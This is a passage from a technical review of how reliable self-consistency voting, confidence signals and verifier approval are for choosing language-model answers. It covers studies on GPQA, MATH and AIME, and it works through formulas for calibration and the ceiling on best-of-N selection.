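The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, ten independent comparisons would all show a rise only about once in a thousand times. These ten are not fully independent, because both models answered the same questions. Four of the ten 95% confidence intervals are also consistent with no change, and the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single comparison. Even with reasoning off, errors were far from evenly spread. On MMLU-Pro, an even spread over the nine wrong options would give an index of 0.11, while the measured values were about 0.6.

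The comparison could mislead because reasoning leaves fewer questions with two or more errors, and those questions tend to be harder. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 25 such questions with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only questions on which both modes made at least two errors. One comparison was excluded because only seven questions qualified. The index rose in all nine remaining comparisons, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before matching.

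Reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers, from 522 to 339 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Part of that drop comes from the model making fewer mistakes, so the collision index is better evidence. On the multiple-choice tests, both modes used the same set of options, and reasoning concentrated the errors on fewer of them.

Across all eight model configurations, voting was no less useful with reasoning on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, it removed 16% of errors for reasoning models and 9% for the others. Reasoning makes errors more concentrated, which should make voting less useful, but it also leaves fewer questions on which the vote is in doubt. The danger zone of questions that the model mostly gets wrong was on average 2.7 times smaller with reasoning on (about 1.4 times on GPQA Diamond and 6.5 times on AMC).

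With reasoning on, agreement predicted correctness slightly less well. On the same four benchmarks, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. The difference didn't appear on every benchmark, and weighting votes by confidence didn't reliably improve on a plain vote.

### Agreement on a position

On a multiple-choice question, samples can agree because the model tends to pick the option in a particular position in the list. The options normally appear in the same order for every sample, so this tendency biases all the samples toward the same option.

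Ding tested this on 48 GPQA Diamond questions, 12 for each letter that could be the correct answer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders. The accuracy of the plurality answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.46 to 0.39 for GPT-4.1. With so few questions, the confidence intervals before and after shuffling overlap even for GPT-4.1-mini.

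Both models chose "D" only about 15% or 16% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with 25% for an even spread. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The correct answers were evenly spread over the four letters to begin with, so choosing "D" too rarely should have lowered accuracy about as much before shuffling as after. Chance may account for some of the drop.

The chosen option often changed when the options were reordered, which is more direct evidence of an order effect. GPT-4.1-mini's plurality answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Many answers clearly depended on the order, though some of these changes may come from close votes. Giving each sample a fresh random order would stop a position preference from pushing every vote towards the same option, but it would not remove a preference for the content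 of a wrong option.

### Repeated readings of one unfinished path

To save computation, developers also look for agreement within a single reasoning path. A program interrupts the model at intervals, adds a phrase such as "Final Answer:" and records the answer. If several answers in a row match, the program stops the reasoning and returns that answer. These answers have even more in common than separate samples do, because each is based on the same text as the last plus a little more. If an early step is wrong, every later answer is based on reasoning that includes the error until the model corrects it.

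In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested the method on completed paths to compare each early answer with the final one. They ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model three times on each MATH-500 problem and took a reading of its answer every 64 tokens. When three readings in a row first agreed without hedging words such as "wait", the answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same paths ran to the end. On one problem, the model gave 37 in ten consecutive readings and later reached the correct answer, 46.

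Many early answers seem to arise because the program requires one. Mo and colleagues took readings at the same points with two wordings of the request, using two models and three benchmarks. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a path and 16% of the time in the final third. Two annotators also examined 134 cases in which the readings agreed on a wrong answer. They judged that the model had settled on that answer in 25% of cases and hadn't reached a conclusion in 57%, and they attributed the rest to the format of the reading.

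Requiring a longer run of matching readings reduces the risk but uses up most of the savings:

| Matching readings required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 92% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 13% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8% |

With 12 matching readings, the rule stopped 216 times on an answer the model later abandoned. In 155 of these cases, it prevented the model from correcting a mistake, while in 16 it kept a right answer that the model would have lost. In the other 45, both answers were wrong.

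Mo and colleagues then tested 3,520 variants of the rule against three standards fixed in advance. The strictest required saving at least 10% of tokens while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. No variant met any of the three, and those that kept the accuracy loss within one point saved at most 0.2% of tokens. DEER, a method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, met all three. At the strictest standard, it saved 28% of tokens and lost 0.33 points of accuracy. Stopping early can therefore save tokens with little loss of accuracy, but agreement alone is a poor signal of when to stop, at least on competition mathematics with models of this size.

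Stopping a series of separate samples once they agree is much safer. In Ding's data, such a rule used 60% fewer samples than the full vote of 50 and had the same error rate. Stopping early doesn't make the agreed answer more reliable, because the full vote would usually have returned the same answer.

### How much of a wrong consensus is explained

If a model prefers one wrong answer to a question, even independent samples will agree on it. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the agreement in wrong votes this preference explains. For each wrong vote, they used other batches of samples on the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated votes by drawing answers independently at those rates, and kept the simulated votes that came out wrong. To get the fraction that a fixed preference explains, they divided the average agreement share in these simulated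 votes by the share in the real wrong votes.

On GPQA Diamond questions where the vote among GPT-4.1's samples picked a wrong answer, about 87% of the samples gave that answer. The simulation gave about 79%, so a fixed preference explains roughly nine tenths of the agreement. If the model had spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, the figure would have been about 38%.

| Models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
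|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Five open-weight models | 100–101% | 101–106% |

The figures above 100% come from noise in the estimated preferences, which makes the simulated answers slightly too concentrated.

Differences in prompts could account for the unexplained agreement among GPT-4.1's samples, and this is a simpler explanation than an additional link between the samples. The data come from Ding's study, in which different people wrote different prompts. If the model's most common wrong answer changes with the prompt, an estimate based on other people's prompts will understate how strongly the samples in one batch agree. When Zhang and colleagues allowed for this variation between batches, the simulation produced more agreement on AIME than the real votes had. The data can't confirm that prompts explain the gap, because the GPT-4.1 and open-weight samples differ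 in both the models used and how they were collected.

The open-weight result is roughly what one should expect. Zhang and colleagues collected those samples with a fixed procedure, and separate samples from one model with one prompt are independent draws from the same set of probabilities, which alone determine how often the samples agree. The analysis doesn't identify why these probabilities favour a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training, but tested neither.

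## How far agreement and confidence overstate correctness

On hard questions, an answer that 80% of a model's samples agree on can be far less than 80% likely to be right, because the model can produce the same wrong answer in most of its samples. Developers also use other signals, such as token probabilities and the model's ratings of its own answers, to choose among paths that disagree and to decide whether to trust the chosen answer.

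### How the signals work

The agreement share needs only a count of final answers. The other signals give each path its own score.

| Signal | Computation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement share | Samples that give the plurality answer, divided by all samples | 40 of 50 samples agree: 0.8 |
| Average token probability | Geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the path | Tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5: (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/3) = 0.71 |
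| Token entropy | −Σ p ln p over the possible next tokens, averaged over the path | Two equally likely tokens at a step: 0.69; one certain token: 0 |
| Stated confidence | The number a model writes when asked to rate its answer | "85" out of 100: 0.85 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to "1" or "True" when asked to mark its answer | 0.93 on "1": 0.93 |

Perplexity, a common measure in this literature, is 1 divided by the average token probability (1.41 in the example), so both measures rank paths in the same order. Token entropy differs from the semantic entropy described earlier, which measures how much the answers vary across samples. A rating can also come from another model, as in *VecCISC* (2026), which prompts a critic model to read an answer with its reasoning and rate its confidence from 0 to 1.

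A newer signal, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln(V · pᵢⱼ)

In this formula, n is the number of tokens in the path, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary token j at step i. Equal probabilities give a score of 0. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08, while 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 give 3.80. The leading token's probability hardly changed, but the score nearly doubled because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, however unlikely the token is.

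### An audit of agreement

Ding's course data contain 265,000 samples in 5,300 sets of 50. Each set is one participant's run of one question with one model and prompt. For twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, Ding computed the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the plurality answer was right. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. All twelve were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the plurality answer tended to be right more often when agreement was higher, but the relationship was loose.

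The table shows four of the GPQA results. "Plain" prompts are those not designed to make the model reason step by step.

| Model and prompt | Mean agreement | Plurality answer right | Calibration error | Sets with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, plain | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, plain | 0.80 | 52% | 0.30 | 59% | 39% |
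| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%). All its plurality answers together were wrong 52% of the time, so keeping only the high-agreement ones lowered the error rate by just four points. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step prompts, the same filter lowered the error rate from 42% to 28%.

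In every row, the calibration error is almost exactly the gap between mean agreement and accuracy. For GPT-4.1, the gap is 0.89 − 0.48 = 0.41. Agreement was therefore too high at nearly every level, because a mix of overestimates and underestimates would have partly cancelled in the gap but not in the calibration error.

GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, but its answers were no more accurate, and agreement predicted correctness significantly less well for GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks. This can make systems less accurate if they pass a question to a larger model when a smaller one's samples disagree. In Ding's simulation, such a system was less accurate than using GPT-4.1-mini for every question.

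The course data have weaknesses because the participants took the same course and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which versions of the models they used or when. Ding therefore reran the comparison with one fixed prompt and recorded versions, taking 20 samples on each of 48 GPQA questions. Both models got 48% right. Mean agreement was 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for GPT-4.1-mini, close to the course data. The calibration errors were 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for GPT-4.1-mini, and the correlations were 0.35 and 0.41, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The rerun supports the finding that GPT-4.1 agreed more without being right more often, but it is too small to confirm that agreement is a worse guide for GPT-4.1.

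The 48% figure also comes from plain prompts. Ding tried step-by-step prompts only on GPT-4.1-mini, and 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. That rate is closer to what a vote over full reasoning paths would give.

### Evidence from newer models

In a small check, Ding sampled three Claude models ten times per question on 48 GPQA questions. Answers with at least 80% agreement were wrong 43% of the time for Haiku 4.5, 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7. Opus had the highest mean agreement, 0.94, but its most common answer was right on only 58% of questions, compared with 63% for Sonnet.

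These accuracies look suspiciously low. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3-32B, a much smaller open model, got 69% of its samples right on the full GPQA Diamond with reasoning on. The 48 questions may have been unusually hard, or errors in the answer key, prompts or grading may have lowered the Claude scores. Any of these would make the models look more overconfident than they are in normal use.

Bahuguna also cites the test of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, in which 60% of all errors came with a consistency of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the question. This figure is the share of wrong answers that were highly consistent, whereas Ding's 48% is the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong. The two models were right about nine times in ten, so consistent errors made up only about 6% of all answers. If 85% of answers had reached a consistency of at least 0.8, about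 7% of those would have been wrong. On tasks a model does well, highly consistent answers can therefore have a low error rate and still include most of the remaining errors.

### Why multiple choice makes agreement look worse

Agreement overstates correctness less when the model produces an answer than when it chooses one from a list. On a four-option question, the plurality answer always has at least a quarter of the samples, even if the model is guessing. On a maths problem, wrong answers can scatter over many numbers, so agreement can fall much lower when the model can't solve the problem.

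Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, measured this on four maths benchmarks. They took 64 or 128 samples per problem from InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, a small model specialised in maths. On AIME, only 9.4% of the plurality answers were right, but the calibration error of agreement was 0.14, far below the 0.41 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA. Averages over the four benchmarks show how much worse the other signals were:

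| Signal used to choose the answer | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 24.8% | 0.13 |
| Token probability | 21.9% | 0.73 |
| True/false self-judgement | 10.8% | 0.72 |

Guessing also limits how well any signal can rank answers on a multiple-choice test. Althoubi derives the limit by assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly. With accuracy a and chance rate c, it knows a fraction K = (a − c) / (1 − c) of the answers. A perfect signal would put every known answer above every wrong one, but it could only order lucky and unlucky guesses at random. The highest possible AUROC is then:

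K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its readable answers on GPQA Diamond, where chance is 25%. If every answer was either correct without guessing or a random guess, 18.1% were correct without guessing, and 53% of the correct answers were lucky guesses. Under that assumption, the best possible AUROC was 0.735 rather than 1, which makes the 0.605 that agreement achieved look less poor.

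Across all five of Althoubi's benchmarks, agreement had an AUROC between 0.845 and 0.898 for each of the eight models, better than any other single signal. A fitted combination of six signals, including agreement, did no better on the four benchmarks Althoubi had not used for fitting. GPQA is therefore an unfavourable case for agreement, and Ding's low correlations there don't hold in general.

A confidence threshold chosen for one model may still fail on another. Althoubi fitted a combination on Gemma 3 models and applied it to Olmo 3 models. It ranked answers nearly as well as one fitted on Olmo 3 (AUROC 0.837 versus 0.870), but its calibration error was much higher (0.343 versus 0.097). A developer who used its scores as probabilities would have accepted far more or far fewer wrong answers than intended.

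### Comparing questions and comparing paths

A signal that only separates easy questions from hard ones can help a developer decide which answers to trust, but a selection rule needs a signal that is higher for correct paths than for wrong ones on the same question.

Bahuguna tested three signals on GPQA Diamond, with the aim of avoiding the votes that do harm. One was agreement. The table shows how often the plurality answer was right at each level of agreement:

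| Agreement share | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

High agreement helped somewhat for Qwen and not at all for Llama, although Llama's top row covers only 35 questions. Bahuguna then built a gate that took eight samples, returned their plurality answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise took a full vote over 64. The gate's accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always taking the full vote, and it used 63% and 71% as many samples. None of the 22 settings Bahuguna tried did meaningfully better than the full vote.

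The design made that outcome likely, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote over 64 will usually pick the same answer. The gate therefore saves samples without changing many results. To avoid harmful votes, a rule would sometimes have to reject the majority answer, which this gate never does.

A second gate used the average token entropy, and it failed because the average barely reflected uncertainty about the answer. In one set of Qwen samples, a path had about 602 tokens, and only one was the answer letter. The mean entropy was 0.2232 over the whole path, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 at the answer token. The average therefore measured how predictable the prose was. On the 151 held-out questions, Qwen's accuracy was 31.8% whether it used the gate, a full vote or a single sample. Llama's was 30.5% with either the gate or a full vote.

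Bahuguna next measured confidence at the answer token alone, using the answer-token margin, which is the log-probability of the option letter the model wrote minus that of the most probable other letter. Bahuguna drew 64 new samples per question from Qwen and fixed the predictions before testing them on 69 questions not used in the exploratory work. Even among samples that disagreed with the plurality answer, the median margin was at least 20.4, which means the model gave its chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the runner-up.

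Across all questions, the margin was above 10 slightly more often for correct samples (82.0%) than for wrong ones (76.2%), a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 9.9; the percentages are rounded). Bahuguna found no sign that the margin separated correct from wrong samples on the same question. On the 186 questions with at least one of each, the margin was above 10 slightly less often for correct samples, by 1.4 points (interval from 5.0 points less often to 2.1 more often).

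This result comes from one small model, and Bahuguna didn't build a selection rule from the margin. A rule that uses only extreme values of the margin, or combines it with other signals, might still be useful. Other signals do differ between paths on the same question. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments, P(True) ranked the correct answer higher in more than half of same-question pairs for every model and dataset, from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on a set of varied reasoning tasks to 81.4% for a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Bahuguna also cites Iwase and colleagues (2026), who cut a reasoning path short and had the model finish it again. The model returned to the path's original answer more often when the path was correct than when it was wrong, in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

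These findings are consistent with each other if the reasoning already determines the answer before the model writes the answer token. The probability of that token then reflects the conclusion already reached in the reasoning path, while a fresh judgement or a second attempt can expose weaknesses in the reasoning.

### How reasoning affects confidence in wrong answers

The relationship between token probability and correctness can reverse when a model reasons before it answers. Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicts whether a sample is correct from six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on that log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Among samples that were alike on the other five signals, a more probable answer was therefore more likely to be correct with reasoning off and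 less likely to be correct with it on.

Althoubi's explanation is that a long argument for an answer makes the answer tokens nearly certain, whether or not the argument is sound. Their probability then mainly reflects how strongly the preceding text favors that answer. The coefficient was negative for all four reasoning models and positive for three of the four other models.

The evidence for a true reversal is weak. At 32 billion parameters, the coefficient for token probability was negative with reasoning off (−0.080) and on (−0.379), but Althoubi fitted the formula once per model and gives no confidence intervals. A negative coefficient in a formula with five other signals also doesn't show that token probability would point the wrong way if used alone. It is safer for developers to check the signal's direction for each model before using it.

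Two other studies that Althoubi cites suggest that reasoning can increase overconfidence. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's confidence more when it is wrong than when it is right. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply.

In Ding's data, by contrast, mean agreement on GPQA barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79, when the same participants switched GPT-4.1-mini from plain to step-by-step prompts. Accuracy rose, and the calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.22. By making more answers correct, reasoning can therefore make agreement less misleading overall, even if it increases the model's confidence in the answers it still gets wrong. However, Althoubi cites Ghosal and colleagues (2025), who forced models to reason past their natural stopping point and found that answers became more varied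 and less accurate.

### Does weighting the vote by confidence help?

Althoubi compared a plain vote over eight samples with seven weighted votes. Six used a single signal as the weight, and the seventh used the fitted combination. Testing these on eight models and five benchmarks gave 280 comparisons. None showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The weighted vote matched the plain vote in 98.5% of cases. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

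Taubenfeld and colleagues report small but consistent gains from weighting the vote. With ten samples per question and P(True) as the weight, accuracy was on average 1.1% higher in relative terms than with a plain vote, so a model at 70% would rise to about 70.8%. The gain was 0.8% for average token probability and 0.4% for a stated rating out of 100. In the same experiments, ten weighted samples matched the accuracy of 18.6 unweighted ones. Such a small gain can match the effect of many extra samples because accuracy rises very slowly after the first few.

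The gain depended on how the researchers scaled the scores. P(True) values for different paths are often close together, so they used a tenth of the questions to tune a temperature that widened the differences. Without this step, the gain fell from 1.1% to 0.8%. For stated ratings, an untuned version of the formula lowered accuracy by 1.4%. Much of the benefit came from breaking ties, since using P(True) only when the plain vote was tied raised accuracy by 0.7%. Ties become rare in large samples, but the full method still gained 0.9% with 30 samples per question, so it did more than break ties.

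The researchers also asked two people to look for flaws in 90 reasoning paths without seeing the scores or the correct answers. They found flaws in 67% of the paths with low P(True) and 33% of those with high P(True). Typical flaws were unfinished calculations and results that matched none of the options. P(True) therefore seems to respond to visible problems in the reasoning, which would make it less useful for detecting a wrong path that reads well.

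Kang and colleagues weight votes by rank, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. They order the N paths by self-certainty and give the path at rank r this many votes:

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

With p = 0 this is a plain vote, and with a very large p the most certain path's answer always wins. Suppose five paths solve the problem of Henry's bike trip, the two most certain give 25, and the other three give 40. In a plain vote, 40 wins by three to two. With p = 1, the paths get 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in order of certainty, so 25 wins by nine to six.

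On MATH, with 64 samples per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best value of p raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.1%, while p = 2 lowered it to 60.0%. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the best value changed with the number of samples and the researchers compared values on the test problems. Self-certainty is more clearly useful when voting is impossible. On a code-writing benchmark, where every program is different, choosing the most self-certain program beat greedy decoding with both models tested.

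Zhou and colleagues provide a theory of what such methods can and can't improve. They treat an answer's vote share as an estimate of whether it is correct and split the expected squared error into two parts:

p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

Here p is the probability that the model gives the answer, n is the number of samples, and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Adding samples shrinks the first term, which is sampling error, but not the second, which is the model's own error. For a wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time, 50 samples leave a sampling error of 0.003 and a model error of 0.64.

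Their method scores each answer by summing the probabilities of the distinct sampled paths that reach it, instead of counting votes. Because each path's probability under the model is known exactly, the estimate can settle faster than a vote count, though this advantage fades when each path is very improbable. As the number of samples grows, the sum approaches the same p as a plain vote and therefore gives the same winner. The method also discards paths with low probability, on the assumption that they are more often wrong.

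With InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, the full method raised average accuracy on the four maths benchmarks from 24.8% to 26.1% and reached the plain vote's best accuracy with at most half as many samples. About two thirds of the accuracy gain came from one benchmark of 387 problems. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, the gains on the four benchmarks ranged from 0.01 to 0.57 points.

### Why the results conflict

In these studies, choosing a path by confidence alone was less accurate than voting. Picking the path with the highest P(True) lowered accuracy by 4.5% in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests with ten samples. Picking the most self-certain path on MATH scored 56.7%, against 63.4% for the plain vote. Token probability and true/false judgements were also less accurate than voting on average in Zhou and colleagues' results. The results differ on whether adding confidence to the vote count helps, and any gains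 are about one percentage point or less.

Part of the conflict arises because Althoubi's 280 comparisons had little statistical power. Each covered 234 questions on average, and the two votes differed on only three or four of them. A weighted vote would have needed about 14 wins and no losses to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so most of the comparisons could not have reached significance, however good the weights were. The overall counts favour weighting. If the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the cases where the two differed, the plain vote was right in at most 43.7%, which implies an average gain of at least 0.2 percentage points.

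Taubenfeld and colleagues had far more data, with about 17,000 questions and nine models. They estimated an average gain of 1.03%, with a 95% interval of 0.96% to 1.10%. That interval is probably too narrow, because they treated the nine models' results on the same question as independent. But the gain appeared in nearly every combination of model and dataset, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

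The signals also differed. P(True) worked best for Taubenfeld and colleagues, but Althoubi doesn't appear to have used it as one of the six weights. Those weights came from six families of signals, one from each, and a probe of the model's activations seems to have represented the family that includes self-judgement. How well P(True) works depends heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues found it hard to get maths-tuned models to rate their own answers, which may be why P(True) did so badly in their tests.

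The gain from weighting also depends on the model and task. Althoubi's models already solved most MATH-500 problems with a single sample, so a better selection rule had little room to help, and weighting added an average of 0.15 points. Taubenfeld and colleagues used older models without a separate reasoning mode, and their largest gain was on MATH, a relative improvement of 2.0% with ten samples.

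Confidence weighting probably helps a little, at least for older models with well-scaled P(True) scores. Its value for current reasoning models is uncertain and would take a large test to establish. If weighting changes 1.5% of answers and the change is for the better 56% of the time, a test of one method on one model would need roughly 32,000 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

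## What a verifier's approval is worth

Agreement and confidence come from the model that produced the answer. A verifier judges each candidate separately, so it can reject a wrong answer that most of the samples share. But verifiers make mistakes too, and the same verifier's approval can be strong evidence on an easy problem but weak on a hard one.

### Why approval means less on hard problems

Let p be the probability that the generator solves a given problem, τ the verifier's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate. A candidate is both correct and accepted with probability τp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, the precision of acceptance is:

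τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator solves a problem 30% of the time, 100 candidates contain 30 correct ones, of which the verifier accepts 27, and 70 wrong ones, of which it accepts 14. So 27 of the 41 accepted candidates are correct, or 66%. If the generator solves a problem only 5% of the time, the verifier accepts 4.5 correct candidates per 100 and 19 wrong ones, so 19% of the accepted candidates are correct. If the generator solves a problem 80% of the time, 95% of the accepted candidates are correct.

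Approval always multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by τ/f, which is 4.5 here. On hard problems those odds start low, and an approved candidate is still probably wrong if the generator's success rate is below f/(τ + f), or 18% with these error rates. The verifier's approval is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, and a developer who measures its precision on easy problems will overestimate its precision on harder ones.

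### The ceiling on best-of-N

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but it doesn't make an accepted candidate more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability of success for a system that draws N candidates and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing, which counts as a failure. With a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p):

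success = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the precision of acceptance, and the second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Only the second depends on N. For the verifier above, the formula gives these percentages:

| Samples | At least one accepted (p = 0.3) | Success (p = 0.3) | Coverage (p = 0.3) | Success (p = 0.05) | Coverage (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
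| 1 | 41.0 | 27.0 | 30.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 61.1 | 83.2 | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 10 | 99.5 | 65.5 | 97.2 | 17.8 | 40.1 |
| Limit | 100 | 65.9 | 100 | 19.1 | 100 |

At p = 0.3, success rises from 27% with one sample to 61% with five, but it never passes 66% however many samples are drawn, while coverage approaches 100%. A verifier that never accepted a wrong candidate would remove this ceiling. Bay and Yearick point out that such verifiers exist in only a few domains, such as formal proofs, and that most other verifiers check a proxy that a wrong answer can satisfy. On a very hard problem, even a small false-accept rate can greatly lower the ceiling. If the generator succeeds once in 100 attempts and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 31%.

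The ceiling applies to picking an accepted candidate at random. A vote among the accepted candidates can do better if the correct answer is more common among them than any single wrong one.

Iyengar's formula applies to a single problem, and putting a test's average success rate into it gives too high a ceiling. Suppose the generator has a 0.55 chance of solving each problem in one half of the test and a 0.05 chance in the other half, so the average is still 0.3. With one sample per problem, 66% of accepted answers are correct, as before. With many samples, the verifier accepts an answer on every problem, and success approaches the average of the two groups' precisions, 85% and 19%, which is 52%. Using the average also overstates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem in Iyengar's MATH data 27% of the time, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems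 were equally hard. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Over a whole test, the share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore grows with the number of attempts, even though precision on each problem stays the same. Easy problems get an accepted answer early, and later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. They used its original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide whether a program was correct.

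They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. A correct submission earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points and no submission scored 0. When the penalty was four points, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models, even with free computation. With larger penalties, it could be better not to use a weak model at all. With small penalties, the best number was much larger for some models. In the two-group example above, with a one-point penalty, the average score is 0.13 with one sample, 0.16 with two and 0.15 with three, and then falls towards 0.04.

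Resampling can't bring a weaker model level with a stronger one if the stronger model's accuracy on a single attempt exceeds the weaker model's ceiling. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many samples they generated.

### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N can also submit the highest-scoring candidate. This needs no threshold, but it makes the result depend on the few candidates at the top of the score range.

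Verifier scores for correct and wrong candidates usually overlap. *UniScale* (2026) reports scores for 105,840 answers to 210 questions. Correct answers had a mean score of 0.88 (standard deviation 0.18), and wrong answers had a mean of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.29). The wrong answers' scores are about as spread out as numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A large set of wrong answers will therefore probably include some with very high scores, although the paper concludes that the score is a reliable signal for ranking. The averages also mix different questions, which tends to make a verifier look better than it is. In Iyengar's data on software patches, a verifier's AUROC was 0.79 across all issues but 0.75 among patches for the same issue.

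A candidate can score high because it is a good solution or because of a scoring error in its favour, and picking the highest score selects for both. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) connects this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The expected overestimate in the winning score grows with the number of candidates compared.

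Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, work out what this does to a correct candidate. They model each score as the candidate's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ. One candidate out of n is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. The best-scoring wrong candidate gains roughly this much from having the luckiest error:

σ · √(2 ln(n − 1))

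The correct candidate has only one draw, so it gains nothing on average. Setting the gain equal to Δ gives the largest pool for which the correct candidate still has the advantage:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 3 candidates if the quality gap equals the scorer's typical error, 8 if the gap is twice the error, and 91 if it is three times the error. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a search over many more candidates.

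As Dalal and colleagues acknowledge, this limit is cautious because it assumes only one candidate is correct. Correct candidates can also have errors that raise their scores. If 30 of 100 candidates are correct, the best correct one gains about 2.0σ and the best wrong one about 2.4σ, a small advantage for the wrong candidates. If only one of 100 is correct, that advantage is 2.5σ. Random scoring errors therefore do the most damage on hard problems, where correct candidates are rare.

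With a very large number of candidates, what matters is the precision at the very top of the score range. Iyengar proves that the success rate of top-score selection converges to that precision, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of all accepted candidates. The table shows how two hypothetical verifiers might score 100 candidates, 30 of them correct:

| Score | Verifier A: correct, wrong | Verifier B: correct, wrong |
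|---|---|---|
| High | 20, 2 | 10, 10 |
| Middle | 7, 12 | 17, 4 |
| Low | 3, 56 | 3, 56 |

If both verifiers accept candidates with high or middle scores, they have the same error rates as the verifier in the earlier example, and 66% of the candidates they accept are correct. But with enough candidates, choosing the top-scoring one succeeds 91% of the time with verifier A and only 50% with verifier B. With five candidates, A reaches 73%, compared with 61% for choosing a random accepted candidate. B peaks at about 55% with six candidates and then declines, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the wrong answers that B rates highly.

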